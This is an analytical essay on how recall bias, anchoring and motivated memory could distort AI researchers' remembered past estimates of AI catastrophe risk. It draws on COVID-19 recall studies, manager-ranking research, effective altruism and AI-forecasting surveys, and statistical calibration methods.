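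Retrospective ratings have worked less well with patients. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, a study of older people in hospital, concluded that recall bias was likely to affect such ratings and that researchers should adjust for it separately. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* tested the method's assumptions by interviewing patients about how they arrived at their answers. The method assumes that people think about "then" and "now" in the same way when they rate both together, but patients' reasoning usually differed more between those two ratings than between the original rating and the "now" rating. When rating "then", patients also often described their initial condition differently from how they had at the time, or had a different period in mind.

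The questions about overall health, quality of life and having trouble with a short walk violated the assumptions most clearly. The researchers suggest that these questions may be the most open to interpretation, although they weren't sure why some questions did worse than others. The term "AI catastrophe" is probably at least as open to interpretation as "a short walk".

The closest match in design to asking AI researchers about their past views is *Flourishing during stages of substance use recovery among members of The Phoenix*, a 2025 survey of an American community for people who want to stay sober. Members first rated how they had felt when they joined and then how they felt now. They may understand their earlier condition better than they did at the time, especially if they were drinking heavily when they joined. But because the community exists to help people recover, they also have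 good reason to expect that they were worse when they arrived. The survey collected both ratings in one sitting, so it can't distinguish better understanding from the effect of that expectation.

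## Do identity and self-interest bend the memory?

Motivated memory means misremembering the past because the wrong version flatters you, justifies a choice you made or suits your group. People can also misremember an old opinion as closer to their current one without any such motive.

The closest analogue to a remembered p(doom) comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when survey researchers asked people for the probability of a harm and later asked them to recall their answers. Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues report four studies in *Historical Narratives about the COVID-19 Pandemic are Motivationally Biased* (*Nature*, 2023), three of them on people's memories of their own answers.

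### How likely did you think you were to catch it?

For the first study, Sprengholz and colleagues resurveyed 1,644 German adults in late 2022. The participants had first answered in the summer of 2020 or the following winter. They rated how likely they were to get infected, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely), and tried to recall their first rating. To help them, the survey described the state of the pandemic at the time of the first survey and showed a graph of cases.

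Of the participants, 1,218 had received at least one dose of a vaccine and 426 had received none. They also answered questions about how much their vaccination status mattered to their identity, such as whether they were proud to be vaccinated or unvaccinated.

Vaccinated people had originally rated their chance of infection at 3.68 on average, but they recalled a rating of 4.30. The more strongly they identified with being vaccinated, the more they overstated their original rating. Unvaccinated people tended to recall lower ratings the more strongly they identified with being unvaccinated. Among people with average ratings, those at the top of the identification scale recalled a rating nearly a point higher than those at the bottom if they were vaccinated, and nearly a point lower if they were unvaccinated.

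When Sprengholz and colleagues predicted recalled ratings from original and present ones, the present rating had a weight of 0.74 (95% confidence interval about 0.35 to 1.13). The original rating had a weight of 0.16 (about −0.25 to 0.57), which they could not distinguish from zero. Because the calculation let both weights vary with vaccination status and identification, these figures probably describe unvaccinated people with little attachment to being unvaccinated, not the average participant. Recall also depended heavily on present ratings for the other questions, such as trust in science and the severity of an infection, so the general pattern is more certain than the 0.74 figure.

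### Warnings and money

In the second study, in January 2023, 3,105 Germans and Austrians tried to recall the answers they had given in a December 2021 survey. Vaccination was again associated with a higher recalled risk. If a vaccinated and an unvaccinated person had both given average ratings at both times, the vaccinated one recalled an infection probability 0.54 points higher.

Sprengholz and colleagues also tried two ways of making people more accurate. They warned one group that others misremember, and entered another in a draw for 100 euros, with more entries for more accurate answers. Neither made a significant difference to accuracy, although both groups spent longer on the task. The median was 94 seconds in the warned group and 61 in the prize group, compared with 45 for everyone else.

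This is weaker evidence against warnings than it sounds. The results were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit, and the warning was unusual. Participants guessed how many people in another study had *underestimated* their past answers, then saw a figure that varied at random from 10% to 90%. Someone who learned that only 10% of people underestimate their past trust in government might reasonably have felt reassured.

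The prize was also tiny, as two of *Nature*'s referees pointed out in the *Peer Review File*. Sprengholz and colleagues therefore ran another study with a prize whose expected value they estimated was about 200 times larger. In July 2023, they asked 906 vaccinated Germans to recall answers from 2021, and offered half of them a chance to win 25 euros. A computer picked one of each person's recalled answers. If it exactly matched the original answer, the person won the money, and the chance of winning fell as the error grew.

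Without the bonus, people with average ratings at both times remembered an infection probability 1.60 points too high. The bonus cut this error by about a quarter, to 1.22 points. Across all six pandemic questions, it also made people's recollections depend slightly more on their original answers.

These people gave the same middling rating in 2021 and 2023, yet they remembered their earlier rating as much higher. A pull toward their current opinion can't explain this error by itself. They may have wanted to remember taking the danger seriously, or they may have assumed that everyone, themselves included, was more frightened in 2021.

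### Motive or anchor?

In *Learning from the past?* (2023), a summary for clinicians, the same researchers argue that the effect of the bonus shows the distortion was "not a result of mere forgetfulness". If people can remember better for a 25-euro bonus, they presumably had some access to the truth all along, and something other than forgetting kept them from it.

But anchoring could explain the effect of bonuses just as well. If people start from their present opinion and adjust too little, a bonus for accuracy gives them a reason to keep adjusting, so their recall improves even if they had no motive to misremember.

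To separate the two explanations, Sprengholz and colleagues also asked people to recall what time of day they had filled in the 2021 survey, which nobody should have a motive to misremember. The bonus had improved recall of the pandemic, but it had no significant effect on recall of the time. In their reply to the referees, they called this "clear evidence that recall bias is indeed motivated". The referee who had pressed them hardest on the point agreed that the effect of the larger payment suggested a motive.

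The details are less persuasive. For the time of day, the bonus raised the weight of the original answer by 0.09, and for the six pandemic questions together it raised it by 0.08:

| | Increase in the weight of the original answer | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 0.09 | 0.076 |
| Six pandemic questions combined | 0.08 | 0.002 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the bonus did nothing. It is lower for the pandemic questions because they supplied several times as many answers, not because the bonus helped more. The experiment does not show whether the bonus worked differently on the neutral question. If it did, the reason may be that people had kept no memory of the time of day, so trying harder could not help them recall it.

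The neutral question also provides evidence for anchoring. The time of day when people took the 2023 survey predicted the time they recalled taking the 2021 survey (a weight of 0.22) about as well as the true 2021 time did (0.18). People have little to gain from recalling one time rather than another, so self-interest probably doesn't explain this. In the first study, people's memories of how satisfied they had been with their lives depended almost entirely on how satisfied they were when asked to remember, and differed little by vaccination status.

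An American experiment shows that what people have just been thinking about can increase the bias. On 15 March 2020, when the United States had 68 confirmed deaths from COVID-19, Herz, Kistler and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Bias and Trust in Government*, asked Americans what restrictions they wanted. A month later, after more than 28,000 deaths, the same people tried to recall their answers, earning 25 cents for each correct one. On average, they remembered wanting stricter measures than they had. Before the recall task, the researchers asked a randomly chosen group what, in hindsight, the government should have done in March. This group's memories shifted further toward the later view.

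Stating an opinion might also create a wish to be consistent with it, but anchoring is the simpler explanation. (Wolfe and Williams found no such effect of question order in their work on spanking, so it may depend on the subject or on how people answer.)

The evidence that motives distort memory is stronger for identity than for money. If people merely anchored on their present ratings, vaccinated and unvaccinated people who gave the same ratings at both times should have made the same average error, but they didn't. Identification with their vaccination status predicted what vaccinated people recalled about the pandemic, but had no detectable effect on the time of day they recalled.

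Even this has an innocent explanation. A woman who got vaccinated might infer that she must have been worried, since otherwise she wouldn't have bothered, and she might be most confident of this if the vaccination meant a lot to her. One referee objected that vaccinated and unvaccinated people differ in many other ways. Sprengholz and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for age, gender, education, income, life satisfaction and performance on a short reasoning test, but they accept that they can't establish the direction of causation. Perhaps people who remember being frightened become prouder of their vaccination.

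Dropout could also have affected the comparison. About 68% of the vaccinated participants in the second study took part again, but only 44% of the unvaccinated did, according to figures in the *Reporting Summary* by Sprengholz (2023). The unvaccinated people who came back for another survey about the pandemic may not have been typical.

Motive and anchoring may also work together. In a laboratory experiment, Maier and Quint (2025) found that people preferred to remember good news and tended to remember whatever resembled current information. These two biases reinforced each other, particularly when people put little effort into remembering. If motive and anchoring do work together, a bonus that makes people try harder could weaken both at once, and it would be hard to tell from the improvement how much each had contributed.

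For AI risk, the two explanations make different predictions. Suppose a safety researcher and a critic of the idea of AI catastrophe both put the risk at 10% in 2019 and still do. If people only anchor on their present view, both should recall about 10%. If identity also matters, as it seems to have in the pandemic, the safety researcher should recall more than 10% and the critic less, and their recalled estimates would make the two camps seem further apart in 2019 than they were.

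### Managers who remembered a better rank

Most people gain little from misremembering how worried they were about a virus. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied memory among store managers at a chain of food and drink shops, where the stakes were more obvious. The chain ranked the managers against one another every quarter and paid them bonuses based on the ranking. The median bonus was about 36% of base salary for the quarter in the top fifth and 13% in the bottom fifth. The company also threw parties for its best performers and described the ranking as the main measure of a good manager.

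As part of the study, researchers asked 239 managers late in 2015 what their rank had been in the second quarter of that year. The managers had learned their rank about two months earlier, from a table listing every manager, and had gone over it with a superior. They couldn't use their phones or talk to one another, and the researchers promised to keep their answers from the company. Anyone who came within ten places of their true rank could earn $1.50.

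Managers at the very top remembered their ranks quite accurately. Those lower down made large errors, mostly in their own favour. Ordinary forgetting should produce some flattering errors at the bottom of a ranking, where people can't place themselves much lower, but about as many unflattering errors as flattering ones in the middle. Huffman and colleagues take the lopsided errors as a sign that managers preferred to remember doing well.

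Managers with flattering memories were also especially likely to predict too high a rank for the quarter then under way. This pattern, too, could arise without any wish to feel good, since a manager who sincerely believes he is better than average could use that belief both to reconstruct his old rank and to predict his next one. Huffman and colleagues acknowledge that other factors might contribute to the overconfidence.

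Two other studies fit the same pattern. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, gave people feedback and found that good news had a lasting effect on their beliefs, while the effect of bad news faded. Huffman and colleagues, describing the same experiment, say that people remembered feedback on a cognitive test accurately at first but with a bias a month later. Fernbach and Walters (2021) report that stock investors remembered their past investments as doing better than they did.

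The managers' errors also show that a public record does not by itself protect memory. Every manager had received the full ranking, so all their colleagues had access to the correct answer. A researcher who once gave her p(doom) on a podcast may be equally wrong about it if neither she nor the interviewer looks it up.

Every manager would rather have ranked third than ninetieth, but a p(doom) of 30% is not inherently better to have held than one of 5%. The direction of any motivated error in recalling a p(doom) therefore depends on the kind of researcher someone would like to have been.

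### What would a researcher like to have believed?

A researcher might want to have seen the danger early. If she now thinks AI could kill everyone, an early estimate of 20% makes her look more perceptive than one of 3%. She might instead want to have been persuaded by evidence, a motive behind many conversion accounts. A low early estimate then helps her more, because it shows that she didn't start with her mind made up. Or she might want to appear consistent, particularly if she has spent years advising governments that rely on her judgement.

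The three motives predict different errors, but only if a study includes people whose estimates have fallen as well as people whose estimates have risen:

| What she would like to be true | She went from 10% to 30% | She went from 30% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| She saw the danger early | Recalls too high an estimate | Recalls too high an estimate |
| Evidence persuaded her | Recalls too low an estimate | Recalls too high an estimate |
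| Her views are steady | Recalls too high an estimate | Recalls too low an estimate |

Among researchers who have become more worried, the wish to have been worried early and the wish to have been consistent both raise the remembered estimate. Among those who have become less worried, the first wish raises it and the second lowers it, although someone who now puts the risk at 10% may no longer take much pride in having been alarmed. The table can't prove that a motive is responsible, because a researcher's implicit theory of change could produce the same errors.

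No published study appears to have measured the effect of any of these motives on recalled p(doom). The findings on the pandemic and on shop managers make such an effect plausible, but they give no basis for guessing which motive is most common among people who work on AI risk.

Researchers' jobs could also bias their memories. Suppose a researcher joined an AI company in 2019 while privately putting the risk of catastrophe at 30%. If she has since become well paid and somewhat less worried, she may be more comfortable remembering that she thought 5%, since few people like to think they took a job building something they considered that dangerous. A colleague who left the same company in protest has the opposite motive, and might remember being alarmed from the start. Both made a major choice that depended on how they saw the risk, as people did when they accepted or refused a vaccine.

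The audience may also change the answer. A researcher might stress her early worry to a journalist and her early doubts to a sceptical colleague, and give each a different number for 2019. At least at first, she would be choosing what to say, but a memory study can't easily distinguish that from a sincere mistake. Huffman and colleagues promised the managers confidentiality, partly to remove any reason to impress their co-workers or employer, whereas a researcher on a podcast answers in public.

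Researchers may also want their field to have had a particular past, so asking them about colleagues instead of themselves would not avoid the problem. In the last of the COVID-19 studies, 5,121 people in ten countries estimated how many of their compatriots had expected to catch the virus in the spring of 2020. In every country, most people's estimates were too high. Yet in eight of the ten, most people underestimated how many had thought the illness could be serious. A researcher recalling how worried her colleagues were about AI in 2019 could likewise be wrong in either direction, and she might make a different error about her own past views. A referee noted that, among the Germans in the first study, people's memories of their own views accounted for only 2 to 6% of the variation in their estimates of other people's.

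## What have surveys on AI risk asked about past views?

No published survey appears to have asked AI risk researchers to recall their earlier p(doom) and checked the answers against a record. Some surveys have asked people whether they have changed their minds, which relies on memory. Others have measured change directly by asking the same people the same question twice. Most of these surveys are about something other than p(doom), such as when human-level AI will arrive or which of the world's problems deserves the most attention.

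### Remembered changes

Several of these surveys come from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Many people came to AI safety through it. Members disagree about which problem, or "cause", should come first. These causes include AI risk, global poverty and animal welfare.

Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* asked people whether they prioritised a different cause now than when they first became involved in effective altruism, and 42% of the 1,944 who answered said they did. Of these, 784 described their old priority, and 57% of these answers named global poverty and 11% climate change. The question didn't ask which cause they had moved to, so the analysts inferred that from other answers. When asked to choose a single broad cause, a little over half of the people who had switched chose the long-term future, a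 category that covers AI and other catastrophic risks.

Among people who chose the long-term future, 55% recalled changing cause since joining the movement, compared with 16% of those who chose global poverty. If these memories are right, many of the people most concerned about catastrophic risks joined with other concerns and changed their minds later, while in the movement.

People can change how highly they prioritize AI risk without changing how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone could put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% throughout and still move AI to the top of her list because she has come to care more about future generations or has noticed how few people work on the problem. She would truthfully report that her priorities had changed a lot but her p(doom) hadn't.

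Memory errors could also have made the 42% too high or too low. People who had forgotten their first priority may have assumed it was the same as their present one, as many voters do after switching parties. Others may have filled the gap with a story that Hurford and Barnett (2017) had already described as common in the movement, in which newcomers start with poverty and warm to AI as they learn more. Highly engaged members were more likely to report having switched, perhaps because they had heard more arguments for switching or because they knew the story better.

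Some machine learning researchers have also said that a single conversation influenced them. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered the future of AI and some arguments that advanced systems could be dangerous. Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work.

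These answers don't show which beliefs changed, by how much or in which direction. A researcher who found the arguments weaker than she had expected could also have said yes. Of the 86 people Gates contacted, 82 replied, but Gates had presented the arguments to them, and some may have said yes to be polite.

During the later interviews, Gates also asked people whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 of 58 said yes. Those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49 among the 50 people who answered both questions), so people did not simply invent the later reports at the follow-up. But some may have said yes both times because they like to think of themselves as open-minded.

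The transcripts provide some evidence of changed views that doesn't depend on researchers' own accounts of changing their minds. Thirty researchers said at some point that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do more or less any human job, would never happen, but nine of them also estimated when it might. In the four cases the analysts checked, the estimate came later in the conversation. These changes concerned timelines rather than risk, and they took place within an hour.

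### The same people, two years apart

The movement's surveys also track how people's priorities changed. Hurford and Barnett matched 184 people who had answered in both 2015 and 2017, using scrambled email addresses to keep them anonymous. They counted how many had raised a cause to "top" or "near the top" priority and how many had lowered it out of that range.

19.57% of respondents (36 people) had raised their rating of AI and 3.8% (7 people) had lowered it. The net gain of 29 people was the largest for any cause. Poverty had a net loss of 8 and politics a net loss of 13.

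Counting only "top" priority ratings makes the shift toward AI smaller and the shift away from poverty larger. By this count, 13.04% promoted AI and 7.07% demoted it, so its net gain falls from 29 people to 11. Poverty's net loss rises from 8 people to 24. Many members had apparently stopped putting poverty first but still considered it very important.

Hurford and Barnett also compared veterans with newcomers. In the 2017 survey, people who had learned about the movement by 2013 were less likely than later arrivals to give poverty a high priority. In the 2015 survey, however, newcomers had been less keen on poverty relief than veterans. The 2017 gap may therefore reflect a change in who joined, rather than veterans losing enthusiasm for poverty relief. Comparing the 184 matched people's answers across the two surveys avoids this problem, although it covers only people who stayed for two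 years and kept filling in surveys.

### Can one subtract the recorded change from the remembered one?

The two effective altruism surveys measured different kinds of change. In 2019, 42% of people remembered changing cause. Between 2015 and 2017, about 23% of the matched group moved AI into or out of the top range (19.57% + 3.8%). Because the measures differ, the gap of about 19 percentage points may not show how much change people imagine.

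It measures nothing of the kind, because the two figures would differ even if everybody had a perfect memory. The 2019 question was about a person's leading cause, whereas the earlier count tracked the rating of a single cause across a fixed line. Two imaginary members show how these can disagree:

| | Then | Now | Changed her leading cause? | Moved AI across the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Poverty top, AI near the top | AI top, poverty near the top | Yes | No |
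| Member B | Poverty top, AI well below | Poverty top, AI near the top | No | Yes |

Member A has switched to AI, but the panel count doesn't include her because AI was always near the top for her. Member B now takes AI much more seriously, so the panel count includes her, but she would correctly answer on the 2019 survey that her priority hasn't changed.

The panel also covers only two years, while the 2019 question goes back to when each person became involved, on average more than three years earlier. The 42% counts every switch between causes, including those unrelated to AI. And the surveys reached different groups of people, which could explain some of the gap.

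Estimating a group's recall error requires figures that share at least a population, question and starting date, and these share none of them. The organisers may be able to run a better test by matching people's 2019 answers with surveys the same people took around the time they joined the movement. That would directly check how well individuals remember their past priorities, though it would not cover p(doom).

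### Timelines and probabilities

Researchers' forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have also been recorded twice. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) followed up on a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered that survey. They received 84 replies and could match 49 people who had answered the same form of the question both times.

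In 2016, the group's combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2062. The survey defined this as existing "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Three years later, the same people's combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2076. The change was not statistically significant, but with 49 people, even a real change of 14 years could easily go undetected, so the result is better read as uncertain than as evidence that nobody changed their mind.

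A comparison of separate samples gave a different impression. The 2016 respondents as a whole had put the 50% date at 2058, and researchers whom Zhang and colleagues contacted for the first time in 2019 put it at 2060. Opinion in the field appeared to have stayed still while the matched people's forecasts moved later. (The new respondents also answered a slightly easier definition, requiring machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.)

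Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to answer again, and they tended to expect human-level AI sooner. This can't explain the change from 2062 to 2076, because both dates come from the same 49 people, but it does make those people less representative of the original sample.

Asking the panel members today what they forecast in 2016 and 2019 would be an interesting test of recall. Surveys since then have found much earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the median had moved to 2047 in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey. A panel member who assumes that everyone's timelines have steadily shortened might therefore remember forecasts moving earlier between 2016 and 2019, when the record shows that they moved later.

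Zhang and colleagues also came close to recording changes in p(doom). They asked people how likely it was that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and the median answer was 2%. But they analyzed the panel's answers to this question together with those of the new respondents, so their results don't show how individuals' estimates had changed.

Later surveys by Grace and colleagues have repeated their extinction questions, but it would be difficult to compare one person's answers across surveys. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods, one type of extinction question has three versions, and each respondent receives one at random. Someone who took part twice could easily have answered two different versions.

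Kestin and Soares recorded changes in individuals' p(doom) before and after their event at Harvard. The 89 people who completed both questionnaires chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%. To calculate averages, Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its range. A move from 59% to 61% therefore counted as a 20-point rise, and a move from 41% to 59% counted as no change.

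The results varied with how familiar people said they had been with the subject. Of the 15 who had known "a little", nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. One explanation is that the arguments persuade people who hadn't heard them before.

However, Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the talk. People who had just raised their estimates might have concluded that they couldn't have known much beforehand, while equally well-read people who were unmoved might have decided that they had heard it all before. The talk may also have shown people how much there was to know, leading them to mark down their earlier knowledge. Any of these would exaggerate the link between low familiarity and changed estimates. The estimates of risk were recorded rather than recalled, but the explanation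 for who changed depends partly on memory. Asking about familiarity before the talk would have avoided this problem.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) also surveyed people before and after they read some arguments, but it measured agreement with statements rather than P(doom). The 111 AI experts rated nine statements on a five-point scale, read a short passage assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Before the reading, the average rating for "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" was 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. The survey can't show whether the safety researchers disagreed this firmly before they took up safety work, because it only recorded their views shortly before and after the reading.

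### A panel that is still running

The largest recent source of recorded change is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project that collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that repeated answers from the same people may help to separate real changes of mind from noise.

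In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel, among other things, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Panel members spread their probabilities over a ten-level scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The institute asked again in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

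Although the averages rose, 74% of people stayed within one level of their original forecast, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. A panel member among the 11% would be misled if she assumed that all her colleagues now expect more from AI and used that assumption to reconstruct her own first answer. A higher number also doesn't necessarily mean more worry, because the scale measures the size of AI's effect, and a cure for most diseases would score highly too.

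The panel answered questions about catastrophic risk in its ninth wave, in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid by 2030.

These estimates are a good baseline for a future test of memory because they are dated and the institute can question the same people again. Researchers running such a test would have to remind participants of the original conditions, since an expert who answered both 2% and 10% could truthfully recall either.

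### The missing comparison

Testing memory takes both a recorded earlier answer and a recalled one, and the main studies have at most one of them:

| | Subject | Recorded earlier answer | Recalled earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Charity, 2019 | Priorities | No | Yes |
| Interviews with 97 AI researchers | Influence on beliefs | No matching measure | Only whether the interview had an effect |
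| Hurford and Barnett | Priorities | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Timelines | Yes | No |
| Kestin and Soares | p(doom) | Yes | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025–26 | Size of AI's effect | Yes | No |

Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* compares effective altruists' current and recalled views, but about satisfaction with their own community rather than AI risk. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, which badly damaged the movement because the company's founder had been one of its main donors. Respondents rated their satisfaction at the time of the survey and recalled their satisfaction just before the collapse. The recalled ratings were about half a point higher on a ten-point scale.

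A year later, the organisation asked people to recall how satisfied they had been shortly *after* the collapse. This time it could compare the recollections with ratings that some of the same people had given in late 2022. Those ratings averaged 7.4, while the same people's recollections averaged 6.9, a recall error of −0.5 points.

That error was large enough to reverse the apparent direction of change. Across the whole follow-up survey, people's present satisfaction was 0.27 points higher than the satisfaction they recalled, which suggested a slight recovery. But among those whom the researchers could match to their earlier answers, recorded satisfaction had fallen by about 0.4 points, although that estimate was imprecise.

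The respondents may have remembered their feelings correctly. As the researchers point out, the full extent of the scandal took time to emerge, and satisfaction fell further in the weeks after the collapse. Someone asked how she felt "shortly after" the collapse might accurately remember a low point that came after she gave her original rating. A researcher asked for her p(doom) "when she joined" could make the same mistake about timing. The size of the error can't be applied to p(doom) estimates, because a feeling about a community after a scandal is very different from a probability of catastrophe.

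Individual forecasters sometimes recall earlier estimates that someone could check. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters estimated catastrophic risks over four months, as Hadshar describes. One participant later wrote that they had put the risk of extinction from AI at 22% during the tournament and were now probably in the 30s. The 22% is R and the figure in the 30s is X1. X0 should be in the tournament's data, possibly more than once, because forecasters worked through four stages and could have changed their estimates between stages.

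Even if the tournament's records show exactly 22%, that would be one forecaster giving one correct number, perhaps after looking it up. It would illustrate how to compare remembered estimates with recorded ones, but not how well other people remember theirs. The 44 AI risk researchers who answered Bensinger's 2021 survey would be a more relevant group, but nobody seems to have asked them what they remember saying.

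## What goes wrong when remembered estimates replace recorded ones?

An analyst who wants to know why people in AI safety give high estimates may have to treat their remembered estimates as if they had written them down at the time. This can mislead him badly, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 400 people entered the field in 2019. Each gave a p(doom) on an anonymous form, and the average was 10%. Half of them have since left. The 200 who stayed had averaged 14% on the form, and they now average 30%. The 20-point gap between all entrants then and the stayers now has two parts:

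- selection: 14 − 10 = 4 points
- within-person change: 30 − 14 = 16 points

The analyst knows the 10% and the 30%. He can't calculate the 14% because the forms were anonymous, so he asks the stayers to recall what they wrote.

Suppose each person recalls the midpoint between their past and present estimates (a = 0, b = c = 0.5). The average recalled estimate is then 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 30 = 22%, so the analyst attributes 12 points of the gap to selection and 8 to change. He concludes that the field is worried mainly because worried people stayed, but four fifths of the gap came from people changing their minds.

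Now suppose the stayers also like to say that they used to be sceptics, and this lowers their recalled estimates by 12 points (a = −12). They recall 10%, and the analyst reports that selection had no effect.

| | Recorded estimates | Recalled, equal pull | Recalled, equal pull and conversion story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers' average at entry | 14% | 22% | 10% |
| Selection | 4 points | 12 points | 0 points |
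| Within-person change | 16 points | 8 points | 20 points |

The conversion story reduces the error in the average recollection from 8 points to 4. It also makes the average recollection match the 10% average for all entrants, which the analyst could easily take as a sign that people remember well. He can't find the mistake by checking that selection and change add up to 20 points. They always will, because faulty memory takes as many points from change as it adds to selection.

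### The general result

The recall equation, R = a + b·X0 + c·X1, applies to averages as well as to individuals. Substituting it into the change the analyst calculates gives:

apparent change = X1 − R = (1 − c)·X1 − b·X0 − a

With the conversion story, this is 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 14 + 12 = 20 points.

If a is zero and the two weights add up to one, the formula reduces to (1 − c)(X1 − X0), so recalled estimates show the right direction of change but too little of it. Otherwise, even the direction can be wrong. If the stayers had been at 30% all along, the conversion story would still produce an apparent rise of 12 points.

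Health researchers have a similar model of how patients judge their own progress. In *The minimal perceived change*, patients remember a baseline that depends on both their original condition and their present one, and they perceive change as the difference between that baseline and their present condition.

Apparent selection also depends on present estimates, although selection should depend only on what people thought when they joined and on who left. Suppose alarming news raises the stayers' average from 30% to 50% next year, and the analyst repeats his survey. With equal pull and no conversion story, their recalled estimates now average 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 50 = 32%. Apparent selection grows from 12 points to 22, even though nobody has joined or left the field.

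### Why the analyst can't work out the error from the answers

The analyst may suspect all this and still be unable to correct for it. He has two averages, R = 22% and X1 = 30%, and four unknowns: a, b, c and the starting average X0. Many combinations fit:

| How memory works | a | b | c | Starting average that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect recall | 0 | 1 | 0 | 22% |
| Equal pull | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 14% |
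| Equal pull and conversion story | −12 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Projection, minus an assumed rise of 8 points | −8 | 0 | 1 | Any |

In the third row, the stayers have become less worried since they joined, but they give the same answers as people whose estimates more than doubled.

Looking at individual answers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose stayers who are 10 points apart today recall estimates that were, on average, 7 points apart. They may have been 7 points apart in 2019 and remember perfectly. Or they may have been only 4 points apart, and equal pull widened the gap to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. Surveying ten times as many people would measure the 7-point gap more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right. *Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet* likewise notes that in studies relying on people's own accounts of what they eat, a larger sample can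 make up for lost precision but doesn't reduce bias.

Borrowing the weights from another subject is also risky. If the analyst assumed, roughly in line with the spanking experiments, that a remembered estimate is two thirds present view and one third past view, he would calculate a starting average of (22 − 20) ÷ ⅓ = 6%. He would then report 24 points of change and −4 points of selection, which would mean that the people who stayed had been less worried than average when they joined.

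The weights for one interval may not apply to another, even within one subject. *Vote recall*, which used a Dutch panel of 29,955 people, found that current party preference affected how consistently people recalled their votes, and that this effect grew with the time between recalls.

### What a few records can do

Correcting an error like this takes information from outside the main survey, as Keogh and White explain in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* (2014). Ideally it comes from a validation subsample, the respondents who have both a recalled and a recorded estimate. Suppose the analyst picks 50 of the 200 stayers at random and finds a dated copy of each one's 2019 form. The paper *mecor* (2021), which describes software for such corrections, calls this design an internal validation study. Everyone gives the error-prone answer, and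 a random subset also has the accurate one.

With R, X0 and X1 for 50 people, he can estimate a, b and c by regression. It is then tempting to turn the recall equation round and use it to calculate everybody else's starting estimate:

X0 = (R − a − c·X1) / b

For the group average under equal pull, this gives (22 − 15) / 0.5 = 14%, which is right. It works badly for individuals, because their recollections also contain random error. If a researcher's recollection is 6 points too low by chance, dividing by b turns that error into 12 points. A smaller b magnifies the error more. Grady and colleagues found values of 0.36 for ratings of Clinton and 0.27 for Cruz, at which inverting the equation would multiply random errors by 2.8 and 3.7, respectively.

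The alternative to the recall equation is to use the same 50 people to predict X0 directly from R and X1. We can compare the two methods using only stayers who now say 30%. Suppose their recorded estimates averaged 14% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the random error in their recollections has a standard deviation of 4 points. If recorded and current estimates pull equally on recollection, R = 15 + 0.5·X0, plus the random error. Ignoring that error and solving for X0 gives X0 = 2R − 30.

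For direct prediction, the weight on R is the covariance of X0 and R divided by the variance of R:

(0.5 × 8²) / (0.5² × 8² + 4²) = 32 / 32 = 1

The prediction must also give 14% for someone who recalls the average of 22%, so the equation is X0 = R − 8.

| She recalls | Inverting the recall equation | Predicting directly |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | −2% | 6% |
| 22% | 14% | 14% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% |

Inversion can produce a negative probability. Its errors have a standard deviation of 4 / 0.5 = 8 points, so it is no more accurate than ignoring what people remember and assuming they all started at 14%. Direct prediction has errors with a standard deviation of about 5.7 points.

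Statisticians have argued for decades about whether to use inversion or direct prediction. *A Dynamic Approach to Linear Statistical Calibration* (2014) traces inversion to Eisenhart in 1939 and direct prediction to Krutchkoff in 1967. In Krutchkoff's simulations, direct prediction had smaller squared errors. *A Statistical Perspective on Inverse and Inverse Regression Problems* (2017) explains that the expected squared error of inversion is infinite in the standard model. Inversion divides by the estimated slope, which can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the answer can be extremely large.

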